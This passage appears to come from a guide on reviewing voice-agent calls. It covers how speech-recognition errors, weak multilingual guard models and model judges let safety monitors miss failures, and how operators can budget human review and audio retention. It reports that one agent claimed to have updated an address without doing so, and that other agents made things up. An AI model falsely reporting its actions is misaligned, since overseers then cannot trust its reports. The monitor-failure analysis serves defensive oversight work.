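In a cascaded system, a monitor that reads the log gets the same wrong text as the agent. If a clinic's recogniser writes "confirm" when the speaker said "cancel", as in the earlier example, the agent's reply fits the transcript and the monitor has nothing to flag. A more capable monitor wouldn't help, because the transcript doesn't show that the speaker said "cancel".

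An operator could run a second recogniser on the recording and look for disagreements, but this will catch errors only where the two recognisers fail differently. Barański and colleagues found that the phrases different recognisers invent overlap strongly. The similarity was highest among three standard versions of Whisper, while the phrases from Nvidia's Parakeet were less like the others.

Two recognisers with different brand names may not be independent. Zolkepli points out that developers have used Whisper's transcripts to train other recognisers, including recent versions of Nvidia's Canary and Parakeet. The developers first filter out text that Whisper has obviously invented, but Zolkepli argues that the new model can still learn to invent text, because it gets few examples where the correct transcript is empty. In a low-resource language, two recognisers may also make the same mistake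 because neither had enough speech to learn from. Agreement between recognisers is therefore weak evidence that a transcript is right, though disagreement is still a good reason to listen to the call.

### Ivry and Watanabe: few errors, a much lower score

The most detailed experiment on how much transcription errors weaken a monitor is *LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026). It started with 100 harmless English dialogues of three to ten turns, written by language models and spoken by synthetic voices. OpenAI's GPT-4o then created 24,000 unsafe versions by rewriting a single turn in each, covering eight categories of harm, such as violence, deception and self-harm, at five levels of severity. Five people checked a sample and recognised 97% of the unsafe dialogues, but they also marked 15% of the safe ones as unsafe.

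A language model acting as judge gave each dialogue a score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). The researchers call their main measure "sensitivity", but it is not the share of failures that a monitor flags. They took the average score of the safe dialogues, s₀, and the average at each severity level, s₁ to s₅. The measure is the smallest gap between the safe average and any of the other five:

sensitivity score = min(s₀ − s₁, s₀ − s₂, s₀ − s₃, s₀ − s₄, s₀ − s₅)

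If the safe dialogues average 0.90 and the level that the judge distinguishes least well from them averages 0.60, the sensitivity score is 0.30. The number of unsafe dialogues the judge would catch depends on the operator's cut-off and how widely individual scores vary.

A text-only judge built on Meta's Llama had a sensitivity score of 0.457 with perfect transcripts. The score fell to 0.282 with transcripts from the large version of Whisper and to 0.288 with those from a much smaller version, even though their word error rates on the unsafe turns were only 1.95% and 5.27%. The judge still put the severity levels in the right order about as well as it did with perfect transcripts.

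Ivry and Watanabe explain that only a few words convey the danger, so a small number of errors can erase it. This surely explains part of the drop in the score, but not its size. By the survival formula, a three-word phrase would come through intact 94% of the time with the larger Whisper model and 85% with the smaller, so lost phrases alone should have lowered the score by about 6% and 15%. It fell by 38% and 37%, and the less accurate recogniser did no more harm than the better one.

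Something else about Whisper's text probably affected the judge, perhaps its punctuation. The judge may also have marked the safe dialogues lower, which would shrink every gap. The result for another judge, MiniCPM, was even stranger. Its score was −0.127 with perfect transcripts, meaning that it rated some unsafe dialogues as safer than the safe ones, but 0.226 with Whisper's. Transcription errors can't have given it better evidence. Still, the scores of a monitor tuned on clean text may shift on machine transcripts, even when nearly all the words are right.

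Even with perfect transcripts, the Llama judge's sensitivity score changed by 0.31 on average depending on whether the unsafe turn came first or last, a larger change than Whisper caused. Whisper's errors also varied by subject. The larger version had a WER of 2.8% on turns about self-harm and 1.6% on turns about violence.

The researchers also had six audio-language models judge the sound, with mixed results. They tested three on the full set. Audio Flamingo scored 0.154 from audio alone and 0.28 from perfect transcripts, with or without audio. Qwen2-Audio gained almost nothing from sound (0.231 against 0.229), while MERaLiON did best with audio alone, at 0.229. All three scored well below the Llama judge's 0.457 and at best about matched its score on Whisper's text. In a separate comparison, Qwen2.5-Omni improved from 0.028 with text to 0.089 with audio, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.08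 with either. Audio also helped these models rank the severity of hateful and deceptive turns.

All of this was clear synthetic English. The experiment doesn't show what happens to a judge when a third of the words are wrong.

### Lost in Speech: English, Russian and Kazakh

Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026) come closer to that situation in *Lost in Speech*. They collected news articles from Kazakhstan in three languages and had language models rewrite them with false or distorted facts, giving 12,013 samples in all. Synthetic voices read every article aloud, and a speech recogniser transcribed the recordings. The word error rate was 7% in English, 9% in Russian and 34% in Kazakh.

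The team then trained four text classifiers to tell altered articles from originals, without access to the sources. The table gives macro-F1, which combines how many items a classifier finds with how often it is right, averaged over the altered and original articles. A perfect score is 1. Each cell shows the score for the written text, then the score for the machine transcript.

| Classifier | English | Russian | Kazakh |
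|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa | 0.843 → 0.841 | 0.841 → 0.827 | 0.893 → 0.874 |
| XLM-R base | 0.828 → 0.832 | 0.814 → 0.835 | 0.873 → 0.826 |
| RemBERT | 0.860 → 0.815 | 0.845 → 0.767 | 0.876 → 0.782 |
| XLM-R large | 0.863 → 0.522 | 0.747 → 0.580 | 0.846 → 0.591 |

mDeBERTa lost less than two points in Kazakh, and XLM-R base lost five there but improved slightly in the other two languages. If transcription errors simply destroyed evidence, all four models should have collapsed in Kazakh. RemBERT's losses do grow with the WER, from 4.5 points in English to 9.4 in Kazakh. The larger XLM-R did terribly in every language and worst in English, where the transcripts were best, so its training probably failed for some reason other than transcription errors.

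The design makes the task easier than spotting a failure in a call, so the results don't show that a good classifier can tolerate a WER of 34% when reviewing calls. People wrote the originals and language models wrote the altered versions, so a classifier can do well by recognising machine style. The team tested this in Russian by having a model rewrite truthful articles without changing the facts. RemBERT flagged 35% of the originals and 100% of the rewrites, and mDeBERTa flagged 22% and 59%, so both relied partly on style. Style runs through a whole article, so a classifier can still detect it when many words are wrong. A phrase that reveals a failure in a call, such as "I never agreed", may occur only once, so a single transcription error could hide it.

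The better classifier, mDeBERTa, also did worse in Kazakh on the more detailed task of identifying what kind of distortion an article contained. Its score fell from 0.676 to 0.560, while its scores in English and Russian rose slightly.

Aristombayeva and colleagues list several other reasons for caution. The synthetic Kazakh speech contained errors, and a native speaker found major differences in meaning between text and recording in 38% of 120 samples. GPT models altered the English articles, while a Gemini model altered the Russian and Kazakh ones, so the differences between languages may partly come from the use of different models. The speech was also all news read aloud, with no conversation.

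A smaller test used 290 false stories that fact-checkers had debunked, translated so that each was available in both Russian and Kazakh. People wrote both the true and the false stories, which removes the most obvious clue to which are false. Using transcripts instead of written text lowered detection scores by up to 6 points in Russian and up to 12.5 in Kazakh. This is better evidence that transcription errors in Kazakh hurt detection, though the loss is still moderate.

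### Failures that a transcript can still reveal

Some failures don't depend on a few easily mistranscribed words. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested speech-to-speech agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks with a simulated English-speaking caller. The agents completed 31% to 51% of the tasks on clear phone audio, and 26% to 38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85%.

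To find out why the calls failed, two people reviewed 91 of them and identified the first serious error in each. The first column of figures covers tasks that most agents failed even on clear audio. The second covers tasks that most agents completed on clear audio but failed under realistic conditions.

| First serious error | Clear audio | Realistic audio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reasoned wrongly | 13 | 16 | 29 |
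| Agent misheard the caller | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| Agent made something up | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Agent failed to respond | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Call ran out of time | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Simulated caller made the error | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The agents were at fault in 77 calls, or 79% of the first group and 90% of the second. Ray and colleagues report those percentages to show that the simulated caller wasn't to blame for most failures. The percentages don't measure reasoning errors, which made up 38% of the agents' failures, or 53% including the cases in which the agent made something up.

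A reviewer can find many of these failures in text. If a caller asks for an exchange and a change of address, and the agent deals only with the exchange, a fairly good transcript will show the omission. One agent said it had updated a shipping address but had sent no command to do so. Its words alone look fine, but a reviewer can see that the claim is false if the log includes tool calls, however badly the recogniser transcribed the caller.

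Mishearing can also leave traces. The most common obstacle was the identity check, where agents got names and email addresses wrong even after the caller had spelled them out. A reviewer can see a run of failed checks in a log in any language, and can also see a long silence if the log has timestamps.

The study probably understates the share of reasoning errors among voice agents in general, because it used only tasks that models had completed under easier conditions. Two text models had completed every task in the first group, and most of the voice agents had completed the tasks in the second group on clear audio. The agents date from late 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may fail differently. Since all the calls were in English, the reviewers could follow what the caller wanted. If half the words in a transcript were wrong, a reviewer might see that the agent exchanged a puzzle but not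 that the caller had asked for a refund.

### Why the worse-transcribed language can look safer

Suppose an operator handles 10,000 calls in each of two languages, 200 calls in each go wrong, and the same monitor reads all the transcripts. The monitor flags 80% of the failures in the first language and 30% in the second. These rates are close to what the survival formula gives for a three-word phrase at WERs of 5% and 34%. In both languages, the monitor also wrongly flags 1% of the calls that went well.

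| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 200 | 200 |
| Failures flagged | 160 | 60 |
| False alarms (1% of 9,800) | 98 | 98 |
| **Total flags** | **258** | **158** |
| Failures missed | 40 | 140 |

Callers in both languages are equally likely to have a bad call, but a bad call in the second language is much less likely to be noticed. The monitor flags 2.6% of calls in the first language and 1.6% in the second, so a manager who compares these totals may send the quality team to fix the first. For the monitor to flag as many calls in the second language, there would have to be about 545 failures, nearly three times as many as in the first.

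Checking the flagged calls could lead a reviewer to make the monitor miss more failures. In the first language, 62% of the flags are real failures, compared with 38% in the second. A reviewer may reasonably decide that the monitor is too sensitive in the second language and raise its threshold. This would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would probably also miss some of the 60 failures it still catches.

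Equal numbers of flagged calls in the two languages would be no more reassuring. Invented text and garbled words can also trigger a monitor, so the false-alarm rate may be higher where transcripts are poor. If that rate were 2% in the second language, the monitor would flag 256 calls there, nearly the same number as in the first, and still miss 140 failures. To correct for this, somebody has to listen to a sample of calls, including ones that the monitor passed.

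## Choosing who or what reviews the calls

Human review is too slow to cover every call, so most calls will get an automatic check or none. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) reports that people checking voice-agent conversations got through 10 to 15 in a six-hour day. At that pace, an operator with 5,000 calls a week would need between 67 and 100 full-time reviewers.

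| Reviewer | What it can miss | Cost | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model reading the transcript | Whatever the recogniser lost or changed, plus tone and other sounds | Lowest, so it can cover every call | Uneven outside the major languages, even on clean text |
| Text model reading an English translation | The same, plus whatever the translation softens or drops | One extra model run per call | Works best where translation is good |
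| Audio-language model | Speech it doesn't understand | Usually slower and dearer than text | Hardly any tests in low-resource languages |
| Several recognisers, compared | Mistakes they all make, and failures in well-transcribed calls | One extra transcription per recogniser | Any language with two usable, independent recognisers |
| Human listeners | Little in the calls they hear, if they know the dialect | About half an hour a call | Any language in which the operator can hire speakers |

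### A perfect transcript would not be enough

Better speech recognition would fix only part of the problem, because monitors also misclassify text that has no transcription errors. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five moderation systems on written sentences in eleven languages. The systems were a keyword list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe text.

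Native-speaking experts wrote or checked the sentences. In each language, about 140 were hateful but contained no slurs or swearing. Another 900 or so looked hateful but weren't, for example because the speaker quoted an insult to object to it. The team measured how often each system scored a hateful sentence higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They compared this with the balanced accuracy of individual native-speaker annotators, which is the average of the share of hateful sentences they recognised and the share of harmless ones they passed. For yes-or-no decisions, the two measures give the same number.

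| | English | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native annotators | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| PolyGuard | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system scored reliably lower than the annotators, by 6 to 55 points. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators were easier to match because they called 55% of the harmless sentences hateful. The larger guard models did much better than the small one in nine languages, but barely better in Arabic and no better in romanised Hindi.

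False-alarm rates alone are very misleading. The large Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless Hindi sentences, the lowest rate for any language, compared with 26% in English. But it missed 77% of the hateful Hindi sentences, compared with 9% in English. The keyword list had its Hindi words in Devanagari script, so it flagged nothing in Latin letters, which meant it raised no false alarms but missed every hateful sentence. In a fairness report that covered only wrongful flags, Hindi speakers would appear to be the best-treated group. *Beyond Word Error Rate* found that recognisers differ in which writing system they use, so an operator should test the monitor on the script that its own recogniser produces.

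Small differences between languages may be due to chance. If a monitor has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages and is tested on 100 cases in each, the highest and lowest measured error rates will still differ by about nine percentage points on average. The gaps for Arabic and Hindi are far larger than that.

The sentences came from templates and covered only hate speech, and developers built the guard models to judge requests to chatbots. None of the eleven languages is truly low-resource, so the results may be better than they would be in languages that are. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that sells an alternative to word-based moderation, though they didn't test its products.

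Even a flawless transcript would not show a reviewer some failures, because they aren't in the words. In *AudioGuard* (2026), Kang, Chen and Li test for sexual conversations that involve a child's voice, and for sounds such as screams or someone breaking in.

### Text monitors in African and Indian languages

The choice of model matters a great deal for text in low-resource languages. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on safe and unsafe requests in ten African languages, including isiZulu, Hausa and Amharic. Nearly half of the guard models had an F1 of 53% or less, when guessing gets about 50%. Some mostly missed harmful requests, while others mostly flagged harmless ones. The closed general-purpose models generally did much better, and a downloadable model adapted to African languages reached 90.6%.

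An operator who uses an off-the-shelf guard model for isiZulu should therefore try a strong general model before concluding that text review can't work. But these are best-case results. A language model wrote the requests in English, Google Translate translated them, and native speakers corrected the translations. Real callers speak less cleanly than this, and the monitor reads a speech recogniser's transcript of what they say.

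A monitor also has to detect when the agent's reply makes no sense. Azime and colleagues found many cases in which a model failed to help with a harmful request only because its reply was garbled or incomplete. Llama 3.1 scored 74 out of 100 for language quality in English and 8 in the African languages. A monitor that checks only for harmful behavior will pass a garbled reply to a caller who needs an ambulance.

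Something similar happens in speech. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on harmful requests in five European languages. The safest was OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2, but 9.9% of its responses were harmless only because it had misunderstood the request.

Language models may be poor at spotting badly written text in low-resource languages. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared model judges' scores for Bashkir text with those of native speakers. The scores correlated moderately on grammar (0.46), but the correlation on whether the text was proper Bashkir was 0.16, which could be chance. On this second measure, the model judges rated the much older GPT-2 above a modern Yandex model, while native speakers did the opposite.

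Results look better for Indian languages. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.88 for a guard model trained on them, with only a small gap to English. In *IndicSafe* (2026), GPT-4o's safety labels in 12 languages agreed fairly well with bilingual people's labels (kappa of about 0.64).

Buyers should ask for kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, because percentages alone can make a judge look more reliable than it is. *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (2026) compared a text model's preferences with those of native speakers in eight languages. For one system, the model and the speakers agreed 76% of the time, but kappa was only 0.19, so chance could account for much of that agreement.

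Many studies never make this check in the relevant language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 papers that mentioned model judges in a large archive of language research. Only 33 used these judges to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings, and four of those evaluated safety.

### Training a monitor on bad transcripts

If a monitor will read machine transcripts, it makes sense to train it on them. Kang and colleagues used a synthetic voice to read written training examples aloud, ran the recordings through a speech recogniser, and trained the monitor on the resulting text, mistakes included. This simple change raised the monitor's accuracy from 90.2% to 93.6% on one set of recordings and from 93.2% to 95.9% on another, reducing errors by 35% to 40%.

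The multilingual results are less encouraging. The team trained the monitor only on English and tested it in 17 languages. F1 was 0.86 in English, 0.69 in Spanish, 0.58 in Arabic and 0.56 in Hindi. A score of 0.56 is too low to rely on the monitor alone for Hindi calls, even though training raised it from 0.42. Training improved scores in every language, and Kang and colleagues describe the results as strong generalisation. The test included no African languages.

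An operator with recordings of real calls should run those, rather than synthetic speech, through its own recogniser and train the monitor on the transcripts, using labels from people who listened to the audio. The monitor may then learn that "a greed" probably means "agreed", but it can't learn to detect a "never" that the recogniser left out.

### Translating the transcript first

Translating calls into English lets an operator use its English monitor for every language, and lets managers read the calls themselves. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, tested translating toxic posts and comments into English before classifying them. This worked better than the best available classifier that hadn't trained on similar data in 13 of 16 languages, but better than classifiers that had trained on similar data in only three of seven languages.

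Translation helped most in languages with plenty of text and good translation systems. Language models sometimes refused to translate toxic text, which is a problem when a reviewer is looking for toxic calls. Further training on translation reduced the refusals but could make toxicity detection worse in low-resource languages.

With a strong model, translating the text into English first may do more harm than good. In *LASA* (2026), people checked GPT-4o's safety judgments on 200 replies. It was right 96.5% of the time when it read the replies in the original language, and less reliable when it read Google Translate's English versions.

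Checking the translation automatically may not work either. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) used a model to check whether translations kept the meaning of harmful requests. In a small Amharic trial, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review had found accurate. Someone who knows both languages has to compare a sample of the translations with the originals.

A translation model may also turn a garbled isiZulu machine transcript into smooth English, so the reviewer loses the clearest sign that something went wrong. The reviewer's screen should show the original text next to the translation, with a button to play the audio.

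### Model judges and people on the same conversations

Singh and colleagues at the software company Sprinklr compared people with model judges on 242 telecom and retail conversations. Three trained annotators and two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, scored the conversations using the same definitions. Like the models, the annotators read logs, alongside an ideal version of each conversation, so any advantage they had didn't come from hearing the caller.

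The telecom results show large disagreements in both directions. The human column gives one annotator's scores.

| Measure | Human | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions for which the agent first got the caller's confirmation | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Cases needing confirmation in which the agent asked for it | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Goals achieved after a recognition error | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

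On the two safety measures, a high score means that the agent asked before acting. Human scores were about three to six times those of the models, depending on the set-up. The annotators thought the agent nearly always asked, while the models rated it as usually failing to ask. An operator who trusted these models would investigate many false alarms. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models overlook safety events, but their own definitions suggest otherwise. One likely cause of the gap is calls that the agent passed to a person, which the models sometimes counted as successes and sometimes as failures.

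The third row is more worrying for anyone who relies on transcripts. The models rated the agent's recovery from recognition errors higher than the annotators did, so they would pass some calls in which a mishearing did lasting damage. The three annotators differed widely on this measure, but in telecom all of them gave low scores. In retail, the models again rated recovery higher than the annotators did, but the gap on safety was much smaller.

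The study compares averages across conversations, so it can't show whether people and models agreed about any particular call. Two reviewers who each fail 20% of calls will look identical on average even if they fail different ones. Some of the data are also odd. One annotator's retail scores are the same in all three set-ups, and a few human scores exceed 1 on measures that should be proportions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are well behind current models, and the paper doesn't give the language of the calls. The study is a good reason for an operator to run the same comparison call by call, but its exact ratios won't carry over.

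### Audio-language models as reviewers

An audio-language model could avoid the recogniser's mistakes, but there is very little evidence that it does in low-resource languages. There appears to be no published test of how well current models judge the safety of calls in isiZulu, Hausa or Amharic. The safety of speech models is also rarely tested outside English. Savoldi and colleagues looked at 38 speech models and found safety results for 11, three of which had results in a language other than English. In their own study, they transcribed the speech and had a text model judge it, because audio-based judges still performed worse.

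Models have had mixed results in judging how synthetic speech sounds. *SpeechCritic* (2026) tested eight models on comparing Japanese recordings with an English original, and all fell short of the agreement between human listeners. In *MINT-Bench* (2026), a model's scores in ten languages correlated with people's scores almost as well as people's scores correlated with each other. Neither result is strong evidence about whether models can review calls, because judging whether a voice sounds cheerful is very different from judging whether a clinic's agent gave safe advice.

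On English dialogues, Ivry and Watanabe found that adding audio helped some judges and not others. In Kang and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 judged the content of speech about as well as their trained text monitor (93.4% against 93.6%), but it identified the voice correctly only 36% of the time. That figure may understate its ability, because the test required it to name celebrities, which commercial models may decline to do. Gemini also took 3.2 seconds per recording, while the team's whole system took 1.4.

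A model that processes sound directly can still make the same mistakes as a speech recogniser. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared speech models with pipelines that transcribe the speech and then process the text. When Microsoft's Phi-4 and its matching pipeline both got a news story's topic wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 94% of the time. On emotion in dialogue, where the words alone aren't enough, the figure was 44%.

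For now, audio-language models are probably most useful for detecting things the transcript leaves out, such as crying, long silences, a second voice in the room or a switch of language. An operator who wants to use one to check wording should first test it on calls that native speakers have already judged.

### Using doubtful transcripts to choose calls

Comparing recognisers can show which transcripts to distrust, but not whether the agent behaved well. The operator runs a second recogniser on the recordings, lines up the two texts, and counts the places where they differ on critical words such as negations, amounts and names. Reviewers then listen to the calls with the most differences. A person should hear any call where one transcript has "cancel" and the other has "confirm".

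Alternative transcripts can also help a model directly. *Auto Review* (2025) describes a system that checks information taken from phone calls. Transcription errors caused the system to approve wrong values, such as a reference with "Rina" instead of "Sabrina" or a number missing a zero. Giving it several versions of the transcript improved the results.

The second recogniser can be a fast, cheap model, as long as it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. That isn't always possible. *Beyond Word Error Rate* found that all the systems it tested made some of the same errors in Saudi and Emirati Arabic.

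Taking a majority vote can make shared mistakes worse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested language models rather than speech recognisers, found that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the minority answer was often worth checking. The same reasoning suggests using disagreement between recognisers to choose which calls to listen to, but not using a majority vote to correct the transcript.

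Shared training data is one cause of shared mistakes, and an operator can ask vendors about it. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026) used two recognisers, one of which its author had trained, so it sensibly gave precedence to the other, independent one when they disagreed on a ranking.

Many recognisers also give each word a confidence score between 0 and 1, and an operator can send calls with low scores to a person. The right cut-off differs between products. In *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), one recogniser's average confidence in the words it got wrong was 0.70, while another's was 0.87. A cut-off of 0.8 would flag a typical mistake by the first recogniser but miss one by the second.

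Noise can lead a speech recogniser to give high confidence scores to words it gets wrong. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Tang, 2025) found that in heavy noise, 10% to 20% of the words and word fragments Whisper produced were wrong but had a confidence above 0.7. Adjusting the scores afterwards reduced the mismatch between confidence and accuracy by 58%. *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* (Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues, 2025) describes retraining Whisper to produce better scores. Even the smallest retrained version beat a standard method on eight unfamiliar datasets.

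Adjusting the scores cannot help with missing words. If the recogniser drops "never" from "I never agreed", there is no word in the transcript to give a low score. A second recogniser may pick the word up, so it is best to use the scores and the second recogniser together. Operators should rank calls within each language, since a single cut-off for all languages may flag nearly every isiZulu call or almost none.

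### Getting the most from human listeners

Human reviewers should listen to the call before they read the transcript. Harrington and colleagues warn that reading a machine transcript while listening affects what people hear, and in a pilot study reviewers missed errors even with good audio. A reviewer who first notes what the caller wanted and what the agent promised is less likely to accept the machine's version of the call.

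Correcting a machine transcript is faster than typing one from scratch only when the error rate is below 30%, according to earlier research cited in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025). The best downloadable recognisers have error rates slightly above that in a typical African language.

Human reviewers also disagree with each other. In one telecom set-up, Singh and colleagues' three annotators put the average number of turns an agent needed to recover from an error at 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9. Two people should review some of the same calls so that the operator can see whether its instructions to reviewers are clear enough.

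### Dividing 60 hours of reviewers' time

Suppose an operator has 60 reviewer hours a week for 4,000 English calls and 1,000 isiZulu calls, and 2% of the calls in each language go wrong. As in the earlier example, the text monitor flags 80% of failures in English and 30% in isiZulu. It also flags 1% of good calls in both languages. That makes 103 flagged English calls, including 64 real failures, and 16 flagged isiZulu calls, including six real failures.

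Reviewers who listen to every flagged call, at half an hour each, spend 59.5 hours and find 70 of the 100 failures. These include only six of the 20 failures in isiZulu, and the reviewers have no time left to look for the other 14.

The English transcripts are good enough to save reviewers time. A reviewer can read the text and play only the flagged passage, which takes perhaps ten minutes. This frees about 34 hours for listening to other calls.

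| Calls | Check | Number | Hours | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, English | Read, then play the passage | 103 | 17 | 64 |
| Flagged, isiZulu | Listen to the whole call | 16 | 8 | 6 |
| Unflagged isiZulu with the most recogniser disagreement | Listen to the whole call | 40 | 20 | about 3 |
| Random, half in each language | Listen to the whole call | 30 | 15 | 0 or 1 |

Reviewers check the random calls to estimate what the other checks miss, so finding few failures among them is not a reason to drop them. Someone who speaks isiZulu must do about 35 of the 60 hours of review, although only a fifth of the calls are in that language.

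The estimate of about 3 failures assumes that failures are five times as common in the most doubtful calls as in unflagged isiZulu calls overall. If the recognisers make the same mistakes, doubtful calls may be no worse than the rest, and 40 of them would contain about 0.5 failures on average. The operator should track how many failures reviewers find in the doubtful calls and spend the review hours on other calls if the number stays low.

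Even three failures a week are few for 20 hours of work. Raising the monitor's sensitivity in isiZulu from 30% to 60% would catch six more a week, for only three extra hours of listening. A better recogniser might achieve that, and Meta's team got large improvements in some languages from five to ten hours of transcribed speech. If isiZulu took as long to transcribe as Bambara, at 30 hours per hour of audio, transcribing five hours of calls would take up those 20 hours a week for seven or eight weeks. During that time the operator would miss about three failures a week that it would otherwise have caught. The transcripts are probably worth that loss, especially since they could also help train the monitor on the recogniser's real mistakes.

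## Deciding whether to keep audio, transcripts or both

Most of this checking needs recordings. If an operator deletes the audio as soon as the transcript is ready, nobody can listen to a flagged call, run a second recogniser or train a monitor on real mistakes. There are also good reasons to delete audio, so the best compromise for most operators is probably to keep all of it for a few months, and after that only a random sample, the flagged calls and any call in dispute.

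### What an operator loses with the audio

In the case of the man whose "I never agreed" became "I agreed" in his bank's transcript, a reviewer who has the recording can find and correct the error in a minute. If the bank kept only the transcript, its record contradicts his account, and neither side can prove that the recogniser dropped a word.

Tone and background go too, including a second voice in the room telling the caller what to answer.

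An operator that deletes the audio also loses the chance to transcribe the call again. Whisper gets nearly every word wrong in a typical African language, but an operator that used it two years ago and kept the audio can now run a much better recogniser on its old calls. An operator that kept only Whisper's text can recover almost nothing. In English, a new recogniser might correct only a few words in a hundred, so keeping audio is most useful in the languages with the worst transcripts.

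### The case for deleting it

A recording can identify the speaker even if the file has no name on it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) describe recordings as especially hard to anonymise, because both the words and the sound of the voice can identify the speaker. The problem is probably worse in a small language community, where a reviewer who speaks the caller's dialect may also know the caller's family.

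Recordings also capture people who never chose to talk to the agent. The EDPB recommends filtering out background noise and other people's voices where possible. This protects bystanders, but it would also remove evidence that a second person was telling the caller what to say.

Stored data can leak, and courts and police can demand it. In May 2025 a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, and the order stood until September. The EDPB notes that police forces inside and outside the EU have shown interest in assistants' recordings, and warns that too much access could discourage people from speaking freely. Stored data can also pass to a new owner. When Character.AI went bankrupt in 2026, 42 attorneys general fought its plan to auction users' chats, including those of 2.1 million minors (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI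 ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

Deleting the audio removes only part of this risk. A transcript can still contain a diagnosis, an address or a quarrel with a husband, and a thief can search transcripts far more easily than recordings.

### Five options

| What the operator keeps | What it allows later | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| All audio, with no end date | Any check, at any time | Little, but it carries the greatest privacy risk and is hard to justify in law |
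| A random sample of calls | Estimating failure rates, testing new recognisers | Settling most individual disputes |
| Flagged calls only | Checking whether the flags were right | Finding out what the monitor missed |
| All audio for a short period | Settling disputes that arise in time, reviewing recent calls | Comparing this year's calls with last year's |
| Transcripts only | Searching and sorting calls by topic, if the text is good | Finding or correcting transcription errors |

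An operator might keep only the flagged calls to save space, on the assumption that these are the calls that matter. In the earlier example of 1,000 isiZulu calls, the monitor flagged 16, of which six were real failures. The operator would keep those 16 recordings and delete the other 984. The table shows what the archive would contain under three different failure rates.

| Real failures in 1,000 calls | Recordings kept | Failures among them | Failures among the deleted calls | Monitor's sensitivity |
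|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 16 | 6 | 14 | 30% |
| 60 | 16 | 6 | 54 | 10% |

The archive is the same in all three cases, so even a careful listener can't tell a perfect monitor from one that misses nine failures in ten. The listener can only work out that 38% of the flags were right.

An archive of flagged calls also misrepresents the recogniser's accuracy. The monitor caught those six failures because enough of the words that revealed them were transcribed correctly. The word error rate on such calls will tend to be lower than on the calls the monitor missed. A monitor retrained on the archive would miss the same kinds of failure, because the archive contains no examples of them.

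A random sample avoids this if selection doesn't depend on the monitor. The simplest method is to draw a random number when the call starts and keep the call if the number is below a set threshold, whatever happens afterwards. The log should record each call's chance of selection, because anyone who later estimates missed failures will need it. Staff mustn't replace calls that are short, noisy or embarrassing.

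An operator can keep a larger share of calls in one language, but it needs to know the language before the call starts. It can usually get this from the caller's menu choice or account settings. Automatic language identification is riskier because it may label isiZulu calls as English, and the operator would then keep too few of them. The operator can guard against this by also keeping a small share of all calls, whatever their language label.

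A random sample of calls is of little use for investigating complaints. If the operator keeps 10% of calls, nine complaints in ten will concern a call it has deleted, so it also needs to keep every call for a set period. It can use past complaints to choose the length. If 90% of them arrived within three months of the call, for example, a three-month period would have covered those. The operator should check these times separately for each language, because callers who have to find someone to write a complaint in English may take longer.

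A complaint about a call should immediately stop the deletion of its recording. Some callers will complain to the voice agent, and a recogniser that garbled the first call may garble the complaint too. A keypad option such as "press 9 to dispute a call" works in any language if the caller understands the instruction.

### The cost of storage

Ordinary telephone audio runs at 64 kilobits a second, or 0.48 MB a minute. A million five-minute calls therefore take up 2.4 TB per channel, or 0.6 TB if compressed to 16 kilobits a second.

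The caller and the agent are best recorded on separate channels, because overlapping speech is harder to transcribe from a mixed recording. Using two channels doubles the storage to 4.8 TB, or 1.2 TB compressed. Uncompressed audio from an app, at about 2.9 MB a minute, would take up 14.4 TB per channel.

Transcripts of the same calls would take about 4.5 GB, so even the compressed two-channel audio is more than 250 times as large. But storage cost is a poor reason to delete recordings, at least for telephone calls. At an assumed price of five cents per gigabyte a month, 1.2 TB costs $60 a month and 4.8 TB costs $240. That is little compared with the cost of review, since reviewers need half an hour to check a single call.

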